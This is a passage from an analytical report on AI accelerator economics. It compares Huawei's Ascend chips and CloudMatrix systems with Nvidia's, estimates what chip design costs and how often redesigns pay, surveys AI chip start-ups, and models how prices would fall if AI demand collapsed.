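Its successor, the 950, has two smaller dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because SMIC's process has more defects than TSMC's. At an assumed 0.3 defects per square centimetre, Feng and Ma's yield formula predicts that 16% of dies are good at the old size and 32% at the new one.

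Huawei sells the 950 with two kinds of memory. The 950PR, for recommendation systems and for reading prompts, has 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s. The 950DT, for training and generating text, has 144 GB at 4 TB/s. Huawei calls both memories its own HBM. Epoch AI doubts this for the 950PR, because a purported photo shows the memory too far from the processor dies to be HBM. The memory is probably more like the low-power memory in phones, which the Chinese memory maker CXMT can produce in much larger amounts than HBM.

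| | 910C (2025) | B300 (2025) | 950DT (late 2026) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (trillion FLOP/s) | 780 | 2,500 | 550 | 4,000 |
| FP8 (trillion FLOP/s) | – | 5,000 | 1,000 | 17,500 |
| 4-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | – | 15,000 | 2,000 | 35,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.2 | 8 | 4 | 19.2 |
| Link bandwidth (GB/s) | 800 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 3,600 |

(The B300 figures are for the version in GB300 racks.)

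The Ascend 950 is slower at 16 bits than the 910C, the chip it replaces. Its whole gain in peak speed comes from shorter number formats, which the 910C doesn't support.

The gap with Nvidia is narrower when memory or link bandwidth limits performance. Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as the 950DT in FP8, but it has only 4.8 times the memory bandwidth and 1.8 times the link bandwidth.

The 950 also trails older Nvidia chips in energy efficiency. A card with a slightly cut-down 950PR and a 600-watt limit does about 800 trillion FLOP/s in FP8, or 1.3 trillion per watt. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, does 2.9 trillion per watt.

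### Speed per square millimetre

Peak speed divided by the area of the processor dies is a rough measure of design progress on a fixed process. The figures for the original Ascend 910 come from its published specifications.

| Chip | Process | Area (mm²) | FP16 (trillion FLOP/s per mm²) | Shortest floating-point format (trillion FLOP/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 (2019) | TSMC, 7 nm class | 456 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
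| Ascend 910C (2025) | mostly TSMC, 7 nm class | 1,330 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Ascend 950 (2026) | SMIC N+3 | 800 | 0.69 | 2.5 |
| H100 (2022) | TSMC, 4 nm class | 814 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| B200 (2024) | TSMC, 4 nm class | 1,600 | 1.6 | 6.3 |

Huawei's 16-bit performance per square millimetre barely rose between 2019 and 2025. The 910C is three times as fast as the original 910 because it has about three times as much silicon. Huawei's early design may have left little to improve, since Nvidia's A100, on a similar process, reached only 0.38 trillion FLOP/s per square millimetre. The 950 gained 17% per square millimetre, and some of that probably came from the denser process. The 950's figures also leave out its separate input and output dies, which makes the chip look slightly better than it should.

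Shorter number formats raised performance far more. With 4-bit numbers, the 950 does over four times as much arithmetic per square millimetre as the 910C does with 16-bit numbers, matching the H100's density in FP8. Shorter formats do compensate for an old manufacturing process, but Nvidia can use them too, and its B200 is again well ahead.

### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei makes up for slower chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips into one scale-up system and competes with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs.

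The system fills 16 racks. Twelve hold 32 Ascends each, and the other four hold switches. Huawei's paper, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), describes servers with eight Ascends, four central processors and seven switch chips. These chips send data bound for other servers to a second level of switches, which connects all the servers. Every Ascend can therefore reach every other one over the same fast network, which Huawei calls UnifiedBus.

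Copper cables can't span 16 racks, so Huawei uses optical links. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical modules of 400 Gb/s in the system, or 18 per Ascend. Nvidia announced a similar optical system for 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production, because it would have cost too much, used too much power and been too unreliable.

The totals below come from Patel and colleagues and from TechRadar's *No Nvidia?*, which gives 180,000 trillion FLOP/s for Nvidia's rack. The power figures are based on an assumed draw of 140 kilowatts for this rack.

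| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Processor silicon (mm²) | 511,000 | 115,000 | 4.4 |
| FP16 (trillion FLOP/s) | 300,000 | 180,000 | 1.7 |
| FP16 per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 781 | 2,500 | 0.31 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 574 | 140 | 4.1 |
| FP16 per watt (trillion FLOP/s) | 0.52 | 1.29 | 0.41 |

Huawei's system does 1.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's rack, but uses 5.3 times as many chips and 4.1 times as much power. Nvidia's rack therefore does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic per watt. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives this ratio as 2.3, and the subtitle of Patel and colleagues' article gives it as 2.6.

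The lead in total speed disappears in shorter formats. Nvidia's rack does 720,000 trillion FLOP/s in 4 bits, a format the 910C doesn't support.

Most of the extra power comes from doing the arithmetic on older silicon, and the optical links account for little of it. An ordinary 1.6 Tb/s module draws about 30 watts. At the same power per bit, 6,912 modules with a quarter of the speed would draw 52 kilowatts, or 9% of the total. Huawei's modules should use less because they have no signal processor.

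Most of Huawei's lead in total speed therefore comes from using more silicon and more electricity instead of better transistors. The links between the chips are a real engineering gain, because 384 slow chips on an ordinary network would spend much of their time waiting. The links also let the system put each expert of a large mixture-of-experts model on its own chip.

Using more electricity to make up for older transistors suits China better than most countries. Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of chips but not of power, since it has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire US grid since 2011.

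### Performance per dollar

CloudMatrix 384 reportedly costs $8.2 million, or about one dollar per 37 billion FP16 FLOP/s. Nvidia's rack would offer the same performance per dollar if it cost $4.9 million. Its 72 GPUs cost $2.9 million at $40,000 each, before the CPUs, switches and cooling. If the whole rack costs $3.5 million, it offers 1.4 times as much FP16 performance per dollar as Huawei's system. Including four years of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour raises Nvidia's advantage to about 1.5 times.

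For the next generation, Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 has 3.4 times the 950DT's speed per dollar at 4 bits and about 2.3 times at 16 bits. The two chips have equal memory bandwidth per dollar.

These comparisons overstate Huawei's competitiveness in two ways. Epoch AI expects Ascend chips to reach a smaller share of their peak speed than Nvidia's chips because Huawei's software is less mature. Nvidia's prices also include a very large profit, so a comparison of production costs would probably favour Nvidia even more.

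### The plan to 2029

Huawei's next steps rely on the same methods. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026) lists these specifications:

| Chip | Planned release | FP8 (trillion FLOP/s) | 4-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 960DT | early 2027 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 288 | 9.6 |
| 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 192 | 2.4 |
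| 970 | 2028 | 3,600 | 14,000 | 288 | 14.4 |
| 980 | 2029 | 7,200 | 28,000 | 384 | 38.4 |

In 2025, Xu announced targets for the Ascend 970 of 4,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP8 and 8,000 trillion in 4-bit formats. Huawei has since cut the FP8 target by a tenth and raised the 4-bit target by three-quarters, so it is relying more on the shortest format. Even so, the Ascend 980's 4-bit speed in 2029 would be below Rubin's in 2026.

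Most of the remaining gain has to come from silicon area. Epoch AI expects the 970 to use N+4, but a 20% gain in density can't by itself make the chip 3.6 times as fast as the 950 in FP8. Huawei will need bigger dies, more dies per package or both, and either would tend to lower yields.

Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area. The first Ascend with stacked logic is due in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack dies in its Feynman chips in 2028, on a process with about twice the transistor density of SMIC's.

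Huawei is scaling up its systems faster than its chips. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD will link up to 8,192 of the 950DT chips in 160 cabinets. Xu claimed that it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's planned Rubin rack, with 56.8 times as many processors. Nvidia was then counting each die as a GPU. If each package counts as one GPU instead, Huawei needs about 114 times as many chips for roughly 6.5 times the FP8 speed.

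### What had shipped by late 2026

*华为开创AI时代计算架构* (母, 2026) quotes Xu as saying that Huawei had delivered more than 1,000 of the 384-chip systems, up from just over 300 a year earlier. If all the systems were full, they contained at least 384,000 Ascend chips.

The 950 was arriving more slowly. In September, Xu described the 950PR's supply as "not very big", according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). Customers were still testing systems with the 950DT, and he expected large-scale deliveries at the end of the year or early in 2027.

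Estimates of total production differ widely, partly because some count dies and others count chips.

- For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascends, up from 507,000 in 2024, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is nearly the same, 800,000.
- For 2026, Bloomberg's sources expected up to 1.6 million dies, including enough for 600,000 of the 910C, as IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relates. At two dies per chip, that is at most 800,000 chips.
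- Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, or about 3 million dies. Half are 950PRs.

Huawei expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Spread over 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each, far below the $20,000 Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. Huawei may keep many chips for its own cloud business, whose revenue it would count separately, or it may be making or selling fewer than Epoch AI estimates.

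Huawei's announcement of a cluster of 256,000 cards of the 950 generation raises a similar doubt. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can make about 320,000 950DTs in all of 2026, so the finished cluster would use 80% of them. Huawei describes the cluster as "being deployed and tested", and it was probably far from complete in September.

### Memory before processor dies

SMIC gets far fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC does, and its production is slower. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to packaged chip, compared with three months on similar TSMC processes. SMIC has enough capacity to make up for much of this. 3DTested reports that half of SMIC's advanced capacity could supply more than 5 million Ascend dies a year, even with a yield below 50%.

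HBM is much scarcer. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910C chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Chinese factories can supply enough HBM that year for only about 240,000 950DT chips, and only if each has 96 GB instead of 144 GB. Smuggled HBM might be enough for another 80,000 chips.

The shortage explains why Huawei designed the 950PR for work that needs less memory bandwidth, which lets the chip do without scarce HBM. The design is sensible, but the chip reads memory at half the speed of the 910C.

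Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. A single cluster can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but China as a whole cannot, because it is also short of chips.

### Who pays for Ascend

Most of the demand for Ascend chips comes from Chinese AI companies that can't easily buy Nvidia's best chips. Export controls therefore protect Huawei's market, even as they hold back its products. Huang has said Nvidia's share in China fell to zero. Xu claimed only that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia there and acknowledged that reliable figures were hard to get.

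US export controls could soon protect Huawei less from competition with Nvidia. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that proposed changes to the rules would narrow the performance gap between controlled and freely exportable chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. Chinese companies could then compare Ascends with much better Nvidia chips.

The Chinese government has its own reasons to continue the effort. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) describes Huawei as leading a national push for self-sufficiency. Xu argues that less advanced chips are worth having if nobody abroad can cut off the supply. If AI demand collapsed, that argument would still justify supporting SMIC, which also makes phone processors, and CXMT, which also makes ordinary memory. It would be a weaker reason to support an 8,192-chip optical system, which has few uses outside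 AI.

A training halt would remove the main purpose of Huawei's largest clusters. Liao Heng, chief scientist of its chip division, said Huawei sized them for six or seven Chinese laboratories that will want to train models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters. But the halt would have to include China. Xu, when asked about American calls to slow down, said Chinese developers should speed up until they too could feel the risks.

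## The cost of a new design every year, for Nvidia and for start-ups

Huawei can count on government support for chips that might not cover their costs. Nvidia has to recover the cost of each design from sales, and start-ups need investors to fund a design before they have any sales. Nvidia sells so many GPUs that design adds only a few thousand dollars to the cost of each, but at a hundredth of the volume, the design cost per GPU would exceed the GPU's price.

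### From a plan to a working chip

Architects first decide what the chip should do and how much area each part may take. Engineers then write code that describes every circuit, and software turns the code into a layout of transistors and wires. In most large chips, only 20 to 30% of this code is new, according to Wong, Patel and Kundojjala's *The EDA Primer* (2026). The rest comes from the company's earlier chips or from suppliers that license ready-made circuits, such as memory controllers.

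Verification, or checking the design, can take up to 70% of the total effort. Engineers simulate the chip with millions of randomly generated inputs. They also load the design into machines full of reprogrammable chips, which run it about 1,000 times as fast as a software simulation. This lets programmers start writing the chip's software months before the chip exists.

The factory then makes a set of masks and the first test wafers, which takes three to four months. The first version rarely goes on sale, and every fix requires at least some new masks and a few more months. Intel's Ice Lake server processor needed six revisions, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*, while Nvidia often finishes this stage in less than a year.

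Large customers also start designing earlier. Wong and colleagues report that companies like Nvidia, AMD and Apple see the design rules for a new process three or more years before production. Ordinary customers, including start-ups, wait for a later version.

### Estimates by process node

The best-known cost estimates rise steeply with each node. The design costs below come from Marvell, a chip designer, as quoted in VBsemi's *Cost Allocation in Semiconductor Chip Production* (2022). The mask costs come from SemiAnalysis and HCLTech's *Generative AI and custom silicon*.

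| Process | Design cost | One mask set |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $43 million | over $1 million |
| 7 nm | $249 million | over $10 million |
| 5 nm | $449 million | – |
| 3 nm | $581 million | $20–40 million |
| 2 nm | $724 million | – |

These design costs are too high for most companies. The consultancy IBS gives almost the same figure for 2 nm, $725 million, of which $314 million is software and $154 million verification. Shilov notes in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* that the estimate assumes a large chip from a company with no earlier designs to reuse. SemiAnalysis worked with several start-ups that spent $50 to $75 million on a 7 nm chip, including software and the first production masks. An academic model in *Chiplet Cloud* (2023) put a 7 nm chip for language models at $35 million.

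Republic World (2025) carried a Reuters report that one version of a large AI chip could cost $500 million to design, or twice that with its software and surrounding parts. Estimates for a single AI chip range from tens of millions of dollars to about a billion, mostly because the chips differ in size and in how much of the design is new.

### Nvidia's $10 billion and its research budget

Huang's figure of $10 billion is much higher still, but it may cover more than Blackwell, since Tom's Hardware described it as spending on Nvidia's "modern GPU architectures and designs". It is believable as the total for a whole generation, because Nvidia spent about $16 billion on all its research in the two financial years before it announced Blackwell.

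The research budget has grown quickly since then. Nvidia (2026) reported $12.9 billion for the year to January 2025 and $18.5 billion for the following year. The total for the four quarters to July 2026 was $23.6 billion, a little under 8% of revenue, calculated using the half-year results that Nvidia (2026) published in August. The budget also covers work on games, cars and software. The Vera Rubin platform alone has seven new chips, including a central processor and several network chips.

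The table spreads several one-time costs over the number of chips made, as *Mozart* (2025) and most other cost models do.

| One-time cost | 5 million chips | 500,000 chips | 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's yearly research, $23.6 billion | $4,700 | $47,000 | $472,000 |
| Huang's figure, $10 billion | $2,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Large AI chip with software, $1 billion | $200 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
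| Start-up's 7 nm chip, $75 million | $15 | $150 | $1,500 |

If a B200 sells for $35,000 and costs $6,400 to make, Nvidia recovers $10 billion after selling about 350,000 chips. A company that sells 50,000 chips can't afford a design that expensive, but it can afford one on a start-up's budget.

Low volumes also lead to different chips. *NoP Generator* (2026) searched for the cheapest way to build a chip like Nvidia's A100 out of several dies. The best design for 10,000 units reused existing dies, so its one-time costs were $51 million and each unit cost $1,800 to make. The best design for 100 million units had one-time costs of $174 million and cost $1,707 per unit. An intermediate design, at $56 million and $1,735, is cheapest between roughly 80,000 and 4 million units. A smaller market would therefore push designers towards older parts, although in this example that raises production costs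 by only about 5%.

### How many sales justify a yearly redesign

A simple model shows how the best release schedule depends on sales. Suppose each redesign costs F, the company sells V chips a year, and a chip earns p more for each year newer it is. Shortening the cycle from T + 1 years to T adds F ÷ (T(T + 1)) to yearly design costs. It also makes the average chip sold half a year newer, which earns an extra Vp ÷ 2. The shorter cycle pays if

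V > 2F ÷ (pT(T + 1)).

Launch prices of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs rose by 14.8% a year, or about $5,200 on a $35,000 chip. Some of that increase covers higher production costs. An analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware put the cost of production at $3,100 for the H100 and $6,000 for the B200, an increase of about $1,450 a year. The rest of the yearly price increase, p, is roughly $3,700.

| Best time between redesigns | Yearly sales if a redesign costs $10 billion | Yearly sales if it costs $5 billion |
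|---|---|---|
| 1 year | over 2.7 million | over 1.4 million |
| 2 years | 0.9–2.7 million | 0.45–1.4 million |
| 3 years | 450,000–900,000 | 225,000–450,000 |
| 4 years | 270,000–450,000 | 135,000–225,000 |

Nvidia's CoWoS wafers in 2025 had room for about 6 million packages the size of a B200. A yearly redesign would still pay if sales fell to half that level. If they fell by 94%, to 360,000 chips, it would be best to release a new design every three or four years.

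The value of p is the weakest part of this estimate. Buyers in a collapse would probably pay less for novelty, which would make the best cycle longer. Competition would shorten it. If skipping a release also cost Nvidia a tenth of its sales, p would rise to about $6,600 and the sales thresholds would fall by more than 40%.

Nvidia could also pay for some design work without its AI datacenter revenue. Its gaming, workstation and car businesses brought in $21.5 billion in the year to January 2026. Spending 20% of that on research, about the share it spent before the AI boom, would come to $4.3 billion a year. That is less than a fifth of its current research budget, but not far below the $5.3 billion it spent in the year to January 2022.

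### Yearly releases, but a redesign every two years

Nvidia used to introduce new datacenter designs at irregular intervals, in 2016, 2017, 2020 and 2022. In late 2023 it told investors that it would move to yearly releases, but only every second release has been a full redesign.

| Chip | First large shipments | Main change | FP16 (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
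| H100 | 2022 | New design and process | 990 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 2024 | H100's processor die with new memory | 990 | 4.8 |
| B200 | late 2024 | New design with two dies | 2,500 | 8 |
| B300 | 2025 | Revised dies, more memory, faster 4-bit arithmetic | 2,500 | 8 |
| Rubin | 2026 | New design, process and memory | 4,000 | 19.2 |

Blackwell first brought in large revenue, $11 billion, in the quarter ending in January 2025. Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter ending in October 2026, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The two redesigns were therefore 21 months apart.

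By the model's estimate, Nvidia sells enough chips to pay for a full redesign every year. The obstacle is probably time rather than money. A design takes several years, new manufacturing processes don't arrive every year, and programmers need time to rewrite their software for each new chip.

The faster schedule has also slipped. In 2024 Nvidia had to change one of Blackwell's masks because too few chips worked, which reportedly delayed Blackwell by about three months. Nvidia also cancelled the four-die version of Rubin Ultra. Rubin CPX, a chip for processing long prompts, was due at the end of 2026 with GDDR7, the memory used in graphics cards. Schilling's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* reports that it is now due in early 2027 with HBM4. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), interim chief executive Colette Kress said at November's results,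 the first since Huang stepped down as chief executive, that the "roadmap is on track".

### What slower releases would cost buyers

If Nvidia skipped the releases between redesigns, buyers would lose no peak FP16 speed, since neither the H200 nor the B300 raised it. They would wait longer for more memory and, in the B300's case, for 4-bit arithmetic that is 1.5 times as fast. Nvidia would also have the least reason to cut these revisions. If a revision cost $1 billion and added $3,700 to the profit on each chip, it would pay for itself after about 270,000 sales.

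Fewer redesigns would do more harm, but how much more depends on where the gains come from. FP16 speed per dollar grows by 40.8% a year, so it roughly doubles in the two years between redesigns. The following cases assume a redesign every four years instead.

If improvements keep accumulating and go into the next chip, the long-run growth rate stays the same. But the average chip on sale is a year older, so buyers get 29% less performance per dollar at any given time.

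If each redesign brings only the usual doubling, no matter how long it takes, growth in performance per dollar falls to 19% a year. Performance per dollar then rises 5.5-fold in ten years instead of 31-fold.

Nvidia's history doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. FP16 speed per chip rose sixfold from the P100 to the V100 in one year, 2.5-fold to the A100 in three years and 3.2-fold to the H100 in two. The truth is probably in between. Transistors and memory cells would keep getting denser because phone and PC makers pay for that, but wider matrix units and new number formats need engineers to work on them.

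Design work is also getting harder. Wong and colleagues report that chip complexity grows by about 50% a year and designers' productivity by about 20%, so the work per chip grows by 25% a year. If Nvidia's research budget grew at that rate while its revenue stayed flat, research would rise from 8% of revenue to 24% in five years. Nvidia could afford that, but it would have less reason to keep a fast schedule. AI tools that write and check designs could slow the increase.

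### Memory on the chip: Groq and Cerebras

Start-ups can't match Nvidia's budget, so most of them bet on a design that is very different from a GPU.

Groq was founded in 2016 by one of the designers of Google's first TPU. Its chips store a model's weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor die, instead of in HBM. Groq's software also schedules each circuit's work in advance for every clock cycle, so the chip doesn't lose time on scheduling while it runs.

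The newest version, Groq 3, has 500 MB of SRAM and reads it at 150 TB/s, according to Mujtaba in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*. It can read its whole memory in 3.3 microseconds, while Rubin takes 15 milliseconds to read its own. That makes Groq 3 very good at generating text quickly for a single user. But its memory is small, so a model with 1 trillion parameters in NVFP4, which fits on two Rubin GPUs, needs more than 1,100 Groq chips.

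Cerebras gets more SRAM by making a single chip from each wafer. Its third-generation chip measures 46,225 square millimetres, about 57 times the area of an H100's die, and has 44 GB of SRAM. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, such a chip would have about 46 defects, so practically none would be perfect. Cerebras divides the chip into some 900,000 cores and routes data around the broken ones. Each core is about 0.05 square millimetres, so 46 defects would disable very little of the chip.

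### Money raised and customers found

Several start-ups have raised hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The amounts come from company announcements and press reports, and some leave out smaller rounds.

| Company | Technical bet | Money raised | Customers and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | Wafer-sized chip | about $2.8 billion by February 2026 | OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy over $10 billion of computing |
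| Groq | Weights in SRAM, planned timing | about $1.7 billion in its three largest rounds | Developers and Saudi Arabia; licensed its technology to Nvidia |
| SambaNova | Data flows between steps without returning to memory | over $1.1 billion by 2021 | US national laboratories; new chip in 2026 |
| Etched | Circuits only for transformers, the usual design of language models | $120 million in 2024, reportedly $500 million in 2026 | No large sales when it raised this money |
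| MatX | Large matrix unit that splits into smaller ones, with both SRAM and HBM | $500 million in 2026 | No large sales when it raised this money |
| Graphcore | Many small cores with their own SRAM | about $700 million | Sold to SoftBank in 2024 |

Start-ups often depend on one buyer. The Abu Dhabi company G42 accounted for 87% of Cerebras's sales in the first half of 2024, the year Cerebras first applied to list its shares. Cerebras withdrew the application in October 2025, shortly after raising $1.1 billion privately.

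Specialized chips can pay for themselves quickly if a customer is large enough. *Chiplet Cloud* assumed that running ChatGPT on GPUs cost $255 million a year in 2023. At that scale, a specialized chip would justify its design cost if it cut the cost of each token by about 12%. The paper also estimated that a chip optimized for one language model would run others at 1.1 to 1.5 times the cost of chips designed for them. This is reassuring for Etched, but the paper tested only transformers, and a different kind of model could make Etched's chip useless.

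A halt in training might therefore help some of these companies. Operators would still want to generate text faster and more cheaply, and a chip designed for one kind of model would be a safer purchase if nobody were training new kinds.

### Graphcore after the money ran out

Graphcore, a British company, was worth $2.8 billion in 2020. Its 2022 Bow processor was the first to use TSMC's method of bonding two whole wafers together. The second wafer helped deliver power so that the first could run faster.

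Few customers bought Graphcore's chips. In 2022 the company had sales of $2.7 million and lost about $205 million. At that rate, all the money it had ever raised would have lasted less than three and a half years. It cut about a fifth of its staff, warned that it needed new funding and stopped selling in China after US export controls tightened. In 2024 SoftBank bought it for a reported $600 million, less than investors had put in.

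Graphcore launched no new processor between Bow and its sale to SoftBank, so customers who had written software for its chips had no newer Graphcore chip to move to. SoftBank kept the company running and later backed its plans to hire chip designers in India.

Graphcore could not keep going without customers of its own, even while spending on AI chips was rising fast. If that spending collapsed, most of the start-ups in the table would face the same problem at the same time, and fewer buyers would have money to rescue them.

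### How start-up ideas reach Nvidia's chips

Groq is the clearest example of a start-up's design reaching a mainstream product. In December 2025 Nvidia bought a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder and other staff. Nvidia had paid Groq $13.0 billion by January 2026 and another $2.9 billion by July, according to Nvidia's accounts. That is several times what Groq's investors had put in, and more than half of Nvidia's annual research budget.

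In February, Nvidia described Rubin as a platform of six new chips. It later added a seventh, Groq 3, which was in full production by August, only eight months after Nvidia's licence deal with Groq. Making and testing the first wafers takes several months, so Groq had probably done most of the design before the deal. The start-up's investors had paid for an experiment that Nvidia bought once it looked useful.

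The influence of start-ups on other products is harder to trace. TSMC now sells several kinds of wafer-sized packaging, and AMD uses hybrid bonding, but both companies were working on related methods while Cerebras and Graphcore were developing their chips. MatX wants to combine the kind of fast memory Groq uses with HBM, and to avoid the waste that occurs when large systolic arrays process small matrices. Its founders came from Google, so ideas also move from large companies to start-ups.

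If AI demand fell, investors would fund fewer unusual chips, and Nvidia would have less reason to pay billions for one that worked. Universities could keep studying such designs cheaply in simulation, but building one on a recent manufacturing process would still cost tens of millions of dollars, and there would be few customers to cover that cost.

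## Prices if demand collapses: margins and learning curves

A collapse in AI demand would slow the arrival of new designs but make existing chips cheaper. Nvidia sells a B200 for roughly five or six times what it costs to make, so it could cut the price by two-thirds and still cover production. That cut would raise performance per dollar as much as several years of normal progress. After that, prices could fall only as fast as costs, which tend to fall more slowly when factories make fewer chips.

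### What a B200 costs to make

Epoch AI's estimate of about $6,400 has five parts.

| Part | Cost | Share | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, 192 GB | $2,900 | 45% | $14–17 per GB, most likely $15 |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% | TSMC's packaging revenue, divided among Blackwell chips |
| Losses from faulty packages | $1,000 | 16% | 65–95% of packages work |
| Two processor dies | $900 | 14% | $17,000 per wafer, 40–70% of dies usable |
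| Other parts | $500 | 8% | – |

A wafer has room for about 64 dies of 800 square millimetres. If 60% are usable, a $17,000 wafer yields 38 good dies at about $440 each, or close to $900 for two.

Packaging cost is harder to estimate because neither TSMC nor Nvidia publishes a price. Epoch AI started with TSMC's advanced packaging revenue, estimated the share that came from CoWoS and Nvidia's share of that, and divided the result by 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips. It recalculated the total many times, each time drawing random values for the uncertain inputs from plausible ranges.

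The losses from faulty packages are the least certain part, at $420 to $1,700. The price of memory is also disputable. *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of $11.26 per GB for the B200. At that price, and with correspondingly smaller losses from faulty packages, the chip would cost about $5,500.

### Nvidia's margin

Gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs. The B200's gross margin is 79 to 84% at a price of $30,000 to $40,000. *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* (Patel, Xie and Tseng, 2024) puts the H100's above 85%.

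Nvidia's company-wide margin is lower. Nvidia reported 74.8% for the quarter ending in October 2026, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) gives the company's forecast for the next quarter as 71 to 72%. Epoch AI attributes the lower margin to Nvidia selling most Blackwell chips inside servers and racks, and probably earning less on the other parts.

### A price cut worth three and a half years

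If a collapse in demand pushed the B200's margin down to 40%, its price would be $6,400 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about $10,700. Each dollar would then buy 3.3 times as many FLOP/s as at a price of $35,000. At the usual growth of 40.8% a year, a gain of that size takes ln 3.3 ÷ ln 1.408, or about 3.5 years.

| Margin after the collapse | Price | Gain in FLOP/s per dollar | Years of normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|
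| 60% | $16,000 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 40% | $10,700 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 20% | $8,000 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 0% | $6,400 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

The number of years of progress that a 3.3-fold gain represents depends on the trend used for comparison. It is about three years at the 49% annual improvement (range 36 to 66%) that Epoch AI finds for the average dollar spent on chips.

Most buyers would gain less than this, because they also pay for the rest of the server. By Bank of America's figures, a Blackwell rack costs about $3 million, or $42,000 per GPU. If $35,000 of that pays for the GPU and the other $7,000 stays the same, the price cut would lower the cost of the rack by a factor of 2.4. Using Nvidia's company-wide margin of 74.8% also gives a factor of 2.4, equal to two and a half years of progress.

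Nvidia can give up its margin only once. If the price fell to $10,700 and chips then stopped improving, performance per dollar would stay above the old trend for three and a half years and then fall below it. After ten years it would be 3.3 times today's level, compared with 31 times on the old trend. The cut would also leave less money for new designs. Each chip would bring in $4,300 above its production cost instead of $28,600, so Nvidia would need to sell 2.3 million chips to recover a $10 billion design, up from 350,000.

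### Suppliers' profits and unsold stock

The $6,400 also includes the profits of TSMC and the memory makers, which could fall too. Bank of America expects Nvidia to pay $18.40 per GB for Rubin's HBM4 memory, 63% more than for the B200's memory. HBM4 is harder to make than the B200's memory, but some of the increase is probably profit. Li (2026), in *SK Hynix's HBM paradox*, links SK hynix's power to raise HBM4 prices with the surge in ordinary DRAM prices.

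If suppliers charged 30% less for memory, packaging and dies, a B200 would cost about $4,600 to make. At a 40% margin it would sell for $7,700, and buyers would get 4.5 times as many FLOP/s per dollar as at $35,000. Suppliers can't repeat such a cut every year either.

Prices could even fall below production cost for a while. A company with unsold chips has already paid for them, so it may accept any price that beats keeping them. Nvidia is exposed to this because it orders parts far in advance. According to secwatch.observer, its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. The $390 billion equals more than three years of production costs at the latest quarter's rate, although Nvidia might be able to cancel or delay some of the orders.

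### Graphics cards and memory in earlier gluts

Cryptocurrency miners bought large numbers of gaming cards in 2017 and 2021, and both times demand fell sharply afterwards. Nvidia reported that its quarterly gaming revenue fell from $1.76 billion to $954 million at the end of 2018. Its gross margin fell from 64.5% that spring to 54.7%, which is equivalent to a price cut of about 22% if production costs stayed the same. A year later the margin was back at 64.9%.

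The 2022 glut was worse, with gaming revenue falling by 57% in two quarters. The RTX 3090 Ti, which launched at $1,999 in March, cost about $1,100 by September, so each dollar bought 1.8 times as much performance. Nvidia's margin fell to 43.5%, but $1.34 billion of charges, mostly for excess stock, accounted for about 20 percentage points of the drop. By January 2023 the margin had recovered to 63.3%, and Nvidia had launched the RTX 4080 at $1,199, $500 more than the RTX 3080's launch price.

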